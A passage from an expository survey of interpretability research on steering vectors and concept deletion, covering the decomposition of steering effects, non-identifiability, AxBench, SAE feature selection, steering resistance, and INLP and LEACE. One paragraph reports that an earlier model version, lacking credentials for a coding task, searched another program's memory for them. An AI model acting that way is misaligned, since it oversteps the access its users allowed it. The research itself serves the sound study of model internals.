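The formula holds only for small pushes. If the logits in the second row kept changing at the same rate, a push of one unit would raise the probability of "good" from 1% to about 7%, and a push of three units would raise it to about 77%, far more than the formula's 0.02 per unit. A strong push can therefore overcome low responsiveness, but in a real model it often damages the text too and may take the activation outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

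### The three factors in real models

Shafran and Geva studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at five depths each. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and had GPT-4.1-mini complete 304 openings like "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. From these texts they computed a mean difference and a linear probe for each concept. They defined a concept's words as all the tokens that appeared in its training sentences but never in the neutral ones. This list is crude because, with only 243 training sentences of each kind, it will include ordinary words that the neutral sentences happened not to use.

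One experiment tested whether capacity measures sensitivity by pushing activations along 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128. For a small push of strength α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after the push should be about α²/2 times the squared capacity. The measured divergence closely followed this prediction.

A few directions account for most of the output's sensitivity to a push. Shafran and Geva count them with a measure that would equal 30 if a model were equally sensitive along 30 perpendicular directions and insensitive along all others. Depending on the model, the median was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

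Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear probes had 38% more. These margins are small given how few directions strongly affect the output. If Gemma were equally sensitive along 25 of its 3,584 dimensions and insensitive along the rest, a direction entirely within those 25 would have about 12 times the capacity of a typical random one (√(3,584/25)). By this rough comparison, most of a push along a typical concept direction is in dimensions that the later layers hardly respond to.

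To study responsiveness, the researchers steered at increasing strengths and looked at which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent (rated 0.8 out of 1 by another language model), about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5% before the push. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit on which tokens gain probability seems to come mostly from the context. This limit is loose, because the top 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is some 3,200 tokens, which usually hold nearly all of the probability, and fluent steering could still shift probability among them.

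Alignment varied the most from text to text. For each concept, Shafran and Geva took eight neutral texts and computed the direction that would most efficiently promote the concept's words at a given activation in each one. In early layers, directions for the same concept from two different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine was still below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction moved to a different text kept less than a tenth of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. A single direction could still work moderately well in every text. A direction optimised for one activation depends on its peculiarities, which a mean difference averages out.

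Alignment can also matter more than capacity. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers pushed along a direction for green at each token in turn. The last token had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. The word "green", seven tokens earlier, had an alignment of 0.88, and a push there raised the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as a push at the last token.

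In their main experiment, on 16,000 passages of web text, Shafran and Geva pushed along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. The likelihood of the concept words rose most when capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. Low capacity cut this increase by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make the concept words less likely than before the push.

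Part of this result is true by definition, because the product of the factors equals the effect of a small push. The experiment shows that the prediction remains useful for the pushes researchers actually make, and that having exactly one low factor is common, occurring in 26% to 31% of cases. A further test is more convincing because its scoring did not use the word list. The researchers steered at only a quarter of the token positions while the model wrote, and a language model judged the finished text for concept and fluency. Choosing the positions with the highest predicted effect beat choosing them at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average.

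### Restricting a probe to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva also used capacity to build probes that steer better. For each concept and layer, they averaged the model's sensitivity over many texts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and trained a linear probe that could use only those. This "causal probe" detected the concept with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary probe. But its median steering score, which combines concept and fluency, was higher than the ordinary probe's by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama.

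A likely reason is that the later layers are insensitive to some of the coordinates that an ordinary probe uses to cancel noise. Restricting the probe removes these coordinates with little loss in detection. But the causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which takes far less compute. They are mainly useful as evidence about why probes steer badly. Sensitivity also can't depend entirely on the context, since one fixed set of 128 directions helped across new texts.

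All these results concern word probabilities or a judge's rating of the text. The vector behind "great" would do well on all three factors because it changes the logits unequally, favours exactly the listed word, and works wherever "great" is already a plausible continuation. Yet it leaves the sentiment unchanged. A high product therefore predicts control over the output, but we need other evidence to show that the concept has changed.

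A low product is also hard to interpret, because an edit might change a concept whose effects appear only later in the text. Shafran and Geva allow for this by adding up the effects at several later positions. But they hold the intervening words fixed, so the sum leaves out any effect that comes from the model writing different words after the edit.

### The same vector on different questions

Researchers had noticed uneven effects before they had this decomposition. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering vectors worked for some behaviours but not others, had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and often transferred poorly when the prompt changed. Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for an explanation in the activations used to compute the vectors.

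Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each training question appears twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations between the two versions, taken over 250 questions. On new questions, Braun measured how much steering changed the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the non-matching one. A question was "anti-steerable" if steering lowered this difference.

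Responsiveness cannot explain anti-steerable questions, where the vector moves the gap between the two answers' logits in the opposite direction from the one intended. Because this gap is measured in logits, a change in it doesn't depend on how probable either answer was to begin with. When the same vector widens the gap on one question and narrows it on another, the later layers must have turned it into opposite logit changes.

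Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering would work. One was how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction with their average, which is the steering vector. If two questions give differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2), the steering vector is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. Differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) give the same steering vector, but the cosine is above 0.99. Braun found larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions in sets with high agreement.

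The other property was how well the vector separated the two kinds of answer, and better separation was also associated with stronger and more reliable steering. Braun measured separation by projecting the activations onto the steering vector and dividing the distance between the two means by the typical spread (standard deviation) within each group. If the means are 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 4, and the groups barely overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives 1, and they overlap heavily.

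Too little training data is an unlikely cause. For most of the sets, a vector built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500. The wording of the training prompts doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a given answer. For each behaviour, the seven vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. If one kind of prompt produced a vector that worked well for a behaviour, the other kinds usually did too.

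Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That would explain the scattered differences, but so would a question set that mixes several behaviours under one name, each with its own direction. The evidence is also limited to correlations across 36 question sets in one model, so we can use it to predict which sets will contain many anti-steerable questions, but not which questions those will be.

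A direction that separates two groups of activations well doesn't necessarily control the output, as Galeone and colleagues' experiment with invented places showed. Braun's vectors have an advantage because their two groups differ in the answer, which connects the vectors to the output from the start.

### The same question after a conversation

A vector's effect can reverse even when the questions stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They replayed prewritten conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them, then asked it yes-or-no questions.

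They first trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on general questions. To keep the probe from simply tracking the answer the model was about to give, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. In one of the conversations, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After this conversation, the probe rated false answers about chakras as truer than the correct ones, while its readings for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

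These changes can be quick. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing.

For steering, they used a different direction, fitted to the model's activations just before the answer to predict whether that answer would be "yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely, as intended. They also tested the same push on the same questions after two conversations. It made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after one about the model's consciousness.

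The three-word example showed that a word can lose probability because the context favours a different competitor. That can't explain the result here if we measure the effect by the odds of "yes" against "no", because those odds depend only on the difference between the two logits. The later layers must have responded to the push in the opposite way. Lampinen and colleagues did not find out why. The reversal in the probe's readings doesn't settle the question, because the probe and the steering direction came from different token positions.

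### Stronger pushes and further training

Whether a push increases or reduces a behaviour can also depend on the strength of the push. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The feature was active in a session where an earlier version of the model lacked the credentials it needed for a coding task and searched another program's memory for them. Weakening the feature reduced this behaviour, and the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model more often stopped and declined the task as unsafe.

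In other settings, Anthropic found that a moderate increase in the feature made the misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it rarer, at strengths that still left the text coherent. Its explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and something bad about it, so a small increase makes the action more likely and a larger one triggers refusal. Whether or not that is right, a calculation for small increases would give the wrong sign for the effect of the larger ones.

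Training can also change a feature's effect. Anthropic compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to find which features were responsible for changes in misbehaviour. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect under steering did not clearly correlate with how much its activation had shifted. The system card gives no figures for either finding, so it is hard to tell how large or common the changes were.

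The decomposition gives a reason to expect steering effects to change after post-training. Post-training alters the later layers, which changes the Jacobian and the output probabilities, so a feature can be exactly as active as before and have a different effect. A steering result from one version of a model should therefore be retested on the next, even if a probe still finds the same direction.

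## Does successful steering show that the model uses the direction?

Suppose a researcher finds that adding a vector v to a model's activations makes its answers more formal on every prompt she tries, and that this still works after the developers train the model further. This shows that v can steer the model, but not that the model represents formality along v. That would require activations to move along v when ordinary texts become more formal, and the later layers to read formality from v, neither of which she tested.

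Successful steering shows that moving the model's activations along v is sufficient to change the behaviour. To test whether v is necessary for the behaviour without steering, researchers remove the direction instead of adding to it.

Adding a vector v can change the model's output even when v only partly overlaps with the direction the model uses. Suppose the later layers produce formal text whenever the activation's first coordinate is above zero. The second coordinate tracks text length and has no effect on those layers. In the researcher's sample, the formal texts were also longer, so her vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). An informal text has the activation (−3, 1). Adding 4v gives (−0.6, 4.2), and the output is still informal. Adding 6v gives (0.6, 5.8), and the model writes formally. Although v points mostly along text length, a large enough multiple of it still raises the first coordinate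 above zero.

The overlap between v and the direction the model uses determines only how strong the push must be. Here their cosine is 0.6, so a push along v reaches the boundary at a strength of 5 instead of 3. At a cosine of 0.1, it would need a strength of 30. A report that steering worked is therefore little evidence that the model uses v unless it also gives the strength and a comparison with random directions.

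### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector, even in principle. It counts a vector as identifiable if no other vector, except a rescaled copy, gives the same outputs for all prompts and steering strengths.

Their argument uses the approximation from the previous section, in which adding a small vector v changes the logits by Jv. Suppose there is a direction n to which the later layers do not respond, so that Jn = 0. Then for any number β,

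J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv.

Every vector v + βn therefore steers exactly as v does, and there are infinitely many of them.

In the formality example, the later layers ignore the second coordinate, so n = (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3) all raise the first coordinate by 1, so they have the same effect, but the last two point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.8). A researcher who had found only (1, 3) could not tell from the model's behaviour that most of her vector had no effect.

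The proof relies on assumptions it doesn't state. Because J changes with the input, n must be a direction that has exactly zero effect on the later layers' output for every prompt. Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath point to evidence that J has a low "effective rank", but this measure counts only the directions with a response above some threshold, and responses below it can still be nonzero. For real models, the argument is safer as a claim about vectors with nearly the same effect.

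On the other hand, the argument needs much less if we record only a single score, such as how formal the text is, as many steering experiments do. Adding a small vector v to the activation on one prompt changes the score by about g·v, where g holds the score's derivatives with respect to the activation. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the vectors at right angles to g span 4,095 dimensions, and adding a small one leaves the score almost unchanged.

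### Adding a random vector

Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered with v alone and with v plus a random vector of length one at right angles to it, and a classifier scored the trait in the outputs for 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the threshold under which they treated differences as negligible.

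They also compared v with the direction along which the same activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the Cohen's d between their outputs was only 0.19. The sign of the cosine is arbitrary, because the method could equally have returned the direction of greatest variance reversed, with a cosine of +0.54.

Both tests compare one steered output with another, so Cohen's d would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much. The random vector may also have been much shorter than v, since the formula for v does not fix v's length.

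A further test added to v random vectors of the same length and measured the change in the next-token logits. This change was 85% to 105% as large as the change caused by v itself in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as large in Llama. The later layers clearly responded to the random vectors, so the proof does not apply to those vectors.

Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more. But replacement removes v as well as adding the random vector. If a model responded equally to all directions, adding a random vector at right angles to v would change the logits about 71% (1/√2) as much as replacing v with it. In Qwen, the ratio is 67% to 73%.

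The researchers also estimated that at least 86% of the dimensions have no effect on the output. They based this on how activations varied across 200 prompts, not on how the later layers responded, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two. If they took one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the estimate would have been high for any model. Still, the experiments suggest that a push in a random direction can change many logits while hardly affecting a trait score, which would make such scores poor evidence for one particular direction.

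### Narrowing the choice

Recording more outputs on varied prompts can reduce the number of vectors that have the same effect everywhere. For example, if the later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates on a second prompt, (1, 0) has an effect of 1 and (1, 3) has an effect of 4, so the two are no longer equivalent.

Another option is to prefer the shortest vector that has the desired effect, which is (1, 0) in the first example. This gives a unique vector for each prompt, but the vector can differ greatly between prompts, as Shafran and Geva found. Which vector is shortest also depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

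The activations themselves provide further evidence, which the proof does not include. If the activations for formal and informal texts differ by (1, 0) on average, rather than by (1, 3), that is a reason to prefer (1, 0) even though both directions steer equally well. This evidence is not conclusive either, because the difference could come from something else, such as the formal texts being longer. Detection shows which directions vary with the concept and steering shows which of those affect the output, so each method can partly correct the other.

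Venkatesh and Mahendran Kurapath suggest, but do not test, three further assumptions that might single out a vector: that the underlying concepts vary independently, that only a few of them are active at once, or that the right direction keeps its effect when the kind of text changes. SAEs already make the second assumption. In each case, the conclusion depends on the assumption being true, which the model's behaviour under steering cannot confirm by itself.

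### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering separately for the same concepts. It took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of SAE features, for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote examples of each concept. The detection test included difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

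In the steering test, the Gemma models answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to bring the concept into the answer. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

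| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one vector for both steering and detection. For steering, prompting means adding an instruction to mention the concept. For detection, it means asking a separate language model whether the concept is present.

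The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant differences, but ReFT-r1's steering score was more than five times the probe's. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The gap between detecting and controlling a concept therefore extends beyond the few behaviours in the earlier experiments.

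The prompting score shows that the models could usually write about the concepts when asked, so a low steering score for a vector doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. Because the judge evaluates only the text, a high score doesn't mean that the model normally uses the vector.

### Better scores from the same models

Later work raised the scores for SAE features considerably, mostly by choosing different features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make certain words more likely in the output. Few features did both. One feature in Gemma was active on the word "primary", but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". Another was not active on words about hair, yet steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

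Arad and colleagues scored each feature by how much it promoted its associated words after a neutral opening, and discarded features with low scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the remaining features had AxBench steering scores of 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387 in Arad and colleagues' own runs without it.

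Better labels also helped. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several of these sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers. This result suggests that some features both track a topic and control it, and that poor labels had hidden this. But the tags were also simpler concepts than the original labels, and prompting also scored higher with them.

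Researchers have not settled on the best way to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. *From Input to Output* (2026) combined concept labels with evidence about how each feature affects the output. This improved a measure of steering across different filter settings by 23.2% over no filter and by 30.5% over Arad and colleagues' filter, so the older filter apparently did slightly worse than no filter in that test.

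Steering vectors can also be trained directly. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this with an objective that covers both adding and suppressing a concept. They report that it substantially narrows the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

These improvements make AxBench's low scores weak evidence against SAE features in general, but they don't make steering better evidence of what the model uses. The vector behind "great" would easily pass a filter for output effects. Training has the same problem, because an objective that rewards the right output rewards any vector that produces it, regardless of how it does so.

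### Different vectors, shared pathways

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) directly studied how steering vectors for refusal affect a model's later layers. They divided the model into components and the connections between them, then looked for a small set of connections (a circuit) that could carry most of a vector's effect.

Around a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Vectors from three methods, one using a mean difference and two using training, had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while a random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than a tenth.

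This fits the argument that many vectors can have the same effect. Three vectors can point in rather different directions and still share the part that the later layers respond to. But it also makes the steering result more informative than the output alone. Most of the effect disappeared when Cheng and colleagues prevented the vectors from changing the information the model passes between tokens. These vectors therefore relied on computation in the later layers, unlike the vector for "great".

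The shared circuit is evidence that steering vectors can engage mechanisms the model already has. If each vector had created a separate pathway, we would not expect their circuits to be interchangeable. However, some overlap was likely anyway, because all three vectors were applied at the same layer and had to produce similar answers. The circuits also describe the difference between steered and unsteered runs. To show that the model uses the same connections when it refuses without steering, researchers would have to compare them with a circuit for ordinary refusals. Because the study covers only one concept, its findings may not hold for others.

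### Returning to the original question

A steered model can also return to its original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering its activations along an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they asked about calculating probabilities and steered with a feature labelled as body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability. The steering was still active during the new answer, which contained an out-of-place reference to optics.

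The researchers set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In 4,877 steered runs, the model explicitly started again in 7.4% and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of runs. Without steering, none of the models started again in 7,892 runs.

To find features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with their own questions to answers paired with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Removing the contributions of all 26 reduced the share of runs with a restart by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features thus contribute to restarts, but they don't all detect irrelevant text, since about half were equally or less active on it.

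A restart does not require the model to detect the steering either, because reading irrelevant text is enough to trigger one. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an irrelevant answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of runs and usually succeeded. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable runs and succeeded about half the time, so steering makes recovery harder.

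Once the model has written something relevant, that text may help it stay on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the steered model a relevant passage as long as its own correction. Its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage and 54.5 for the model's own corrected text. The passage accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might arise because the model's own correction is more helpful context, or because internal processes counteract the steering. Selection may also explain some of it if the researchers used only episodes that counted as recoveries, since the corrected text in those episodes had improved by definition.

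In the runs where the model recovered, steering changed its words for a while without erasing its task. The question was still in the prompt, available to later computation, and the model returned to it. An observer who saw only the first few sentences would have counted the steering as a success and might have concluded that the model was trying to write about body positions.

We can't infer that the task had changed in the other 96.2% of runs. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they missed any silent return to the subject, and a model might keep track of a question that it fails to answer. When they added an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed it was digressing, the recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, although the first attempts were about as poor as before. The original task was evidently still recoverable in more than 3.8% of runs.

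## Does deleting a direction delete the concept?

If a direction is necessary for some behaviour in a model, the behaviour should fail when researchers delete that direction. Deletion, usually by directional ablation, therefore tests whether the direction is necessary.

Deleting a direction to test whether a model uses a concept can mislead in two ways. The behaviour may survive even though the model uses the concept, because the deletion missed some of the information or because later layers get the concept from somewhere else. Or the behaviour may fail even though the model doesn't use the concept, because the deletion removed something else the model needs. Deleting more directions makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

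### Deleting what a probe finds

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deletes one probe direction after another. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the components of every activation that lie along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless. A second classifier, trained on what is left, may still predict the concept from other directions. INLP deletes those too, and continues until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

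The two-coordinate example used earlier to compare detectors with mean differences shows why one round of deletion is rarely enough. The averages with and without the concept were (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the best detector was (1, −0.8). Deleting the detector's direction leaves the averages 0.62 apart, and a new classifier can still separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.63. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes the concept but also erases everything in the second coordinate, which carried no information about the concept by itself. Deleting the mean difference would have made the averages equal in one step and left the second coordinate unchanged.

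Even in good conditions, probes seem to rely on features other than those of the concept they are trained to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made their setup as favourable as possible to learning only the concept's own features, and the probe still put weight on others. Deleting that probe's direction then damages those other features too.

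*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead uses mean projection, which deletes the direction between the class means. One such deletion was about as effective as repeated rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it changed the similarities between randomly chosen words less.

### Amnesic probing

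Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties to predict words. They deleted a property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any large edit can harm a model, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, the word BERT had to predict was visible in its input, and BERT was 94% accurate before any deletion.

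| Deleted property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word's grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row is a clear case of information that is readable but apparently unused. A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information did not harm the model. The information may still matter in earlier layers. The first row shows very little, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and deleting any 738 of them ruins the model.

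For parts of speech, the errors also support the conclusion. In a version where the model could not see the word, deleting the 12 types cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. The model replaced words like "and" and "a" with words like "rotate" and "final". Harding's criteria require this kind of failure, since a model without parts of speech should confuse grammatical words with nouns and verbs.

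Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%, higher than before the deletion. The retrained step had evidently gained something the original lacked, so a full recovery doesn't prove the original model used the labels in this way.

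### LEACE and equal class means

A deletion succeeds against linear classifiers when none of them can beat the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean, so its average score is the same for every class. Variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss, provided that the loss function is convex, as the usual ones for training linear classifiers are. A constant answer therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

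Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant term) that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation over all texts. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

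r(x) = x − (w·(x − μ))δ,

where δ is the mean difference and w is the best linear detector, scaled so that w·δ = 1. In the earlier terms, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern.

If the concept is present in half the texts in the earlier two-coordinate example, then μ = (0.5, 0). For a text at (0.9, 1), the detector gives 0.4 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and LEACE moves the text to (1.3, 1). The first coordinate rises because the two coordinates are correlated, and 1.3 is the value we would expect in the first if we knew only that the second was 1.

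Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. After INLP deleted 360 dimensions, the tags could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one, while LEACE met its guarantee by deleting 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the most damage at layer 11 when the word was visible, after comparing INLP with random deletion. That comparison had apparently corrected for some of the unrelated damage.

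INLP failed that control in a later replication. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original tests. The table gives BERT's accuracy, which again started at 94%.

| Deleted property | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
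| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two rows, random deletion did more harm than INLP, probably because INLP needed 779 and 765 projections, about as many as BERT has dimensions. LEACE needed 41 and 45, and deleting that many random directions had little effect. Mean projection passed the same test, but it reduced accuracy for grammatical role to 79.5%, compared with 86.8% for LEACE. Two methods can therefore both indicate that a property matters but give different estimates of how much.

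Passing this control also shows that the deleted directions matter, but it doesn't establish that they matter because they separate parts of speech. Those directions may carry a good deal of other information, whereas a few random directions out of 768 usually carry little that the model needs.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

If no linear classifier can recover the concept, the class means are equal in the data used to fit the deletion. A language model's later layers are not linear, so they may still be able to recover the concept. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 when a concept is absent and is 1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. Both means are 0, but the coordinate's absolute value shows exactly when the concept is present.

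Ravfogel and colleagues' first tests of INLP used vectors for words that lean male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern after LEACE in four models that process photographs of faces. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear probes for attributes such as smiling had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE's guarantee has the same limits in language models as in these image models.

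A deleted concept can also remain readable within a subgroup. Suppose we use LEACE to delete "comedy" from the activations for film reviews, and 80% of the comedies have favourable reviews, compared with 40% of the other films. Suppose also that, within both groups, some linear score is still 1 point higher on average for favourable reviews than for unfavourable ones. The comedies' larger share of favourable reviews would then put their average score 0.4 above that of the other films. But LEACE makes the two averages equal, so comedies must score 0.4 lower on average than other films with the same verdict. Anyone who knows the verdict can use this difference to help pick out comedies.

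He and colleagues prove that, for any two associated binary concepts, a deletion cannot hide one both overall and within each value of the other unless it also destroys the linear signal for the other. In their chest X-ray experiment, they deleted the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat a collapsed lung. LEACE left part of that concept in place, since a classifier that knew whether the lung had collapsed could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77. It also hid part of the collapsed-lung signal from a linear probe, whose AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.73, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90.

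Guerner and colleagues used models' next-word probabilities, rather than a probe, to measure how much information about grammatical number, gender and several aspects of restaurant reviews was left outside the direction that LEACE found. On average, deleting the direction removed 64% of the information. They could not tell whether the rest survived because the models encode these concepts non-linearly or because correlations in the data had skewed the direction LEACE found.

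### Zero, the mean or another text's value

Deleting a direction means replacing the value along it, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. Directional ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the average over many texts, and resampling uses the value from another text chosen at random. The table compares these methods with LEACE for the text at (0.9, 1) in the two-coordinate example, where the first coordinate carries the concept.

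| Replacement for the first coordinate | Result | Mean squared change over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 1) | 1.50 |
| Mean, 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 |
| Another text's value, for example −0.7 | (−0.7, 1) | 2.50 |
| LEACE | (1.3, 1) | 0.61 |

All four methods remove the average difference between texts with and without the concept. Setting the coordinate to zero does little harm here only because zero happens to be an ordinary value for it. If every text's first coordinate were 10 higher, it would carry the same information, but setting it to zero would cause a mean squared change of 111.5. The later layers might then fail because they received an extreme value, whether or not they used the concept. Setting the coordinate to its mean avoids this, and the figures for the three methods other than zeroing would stay the same.

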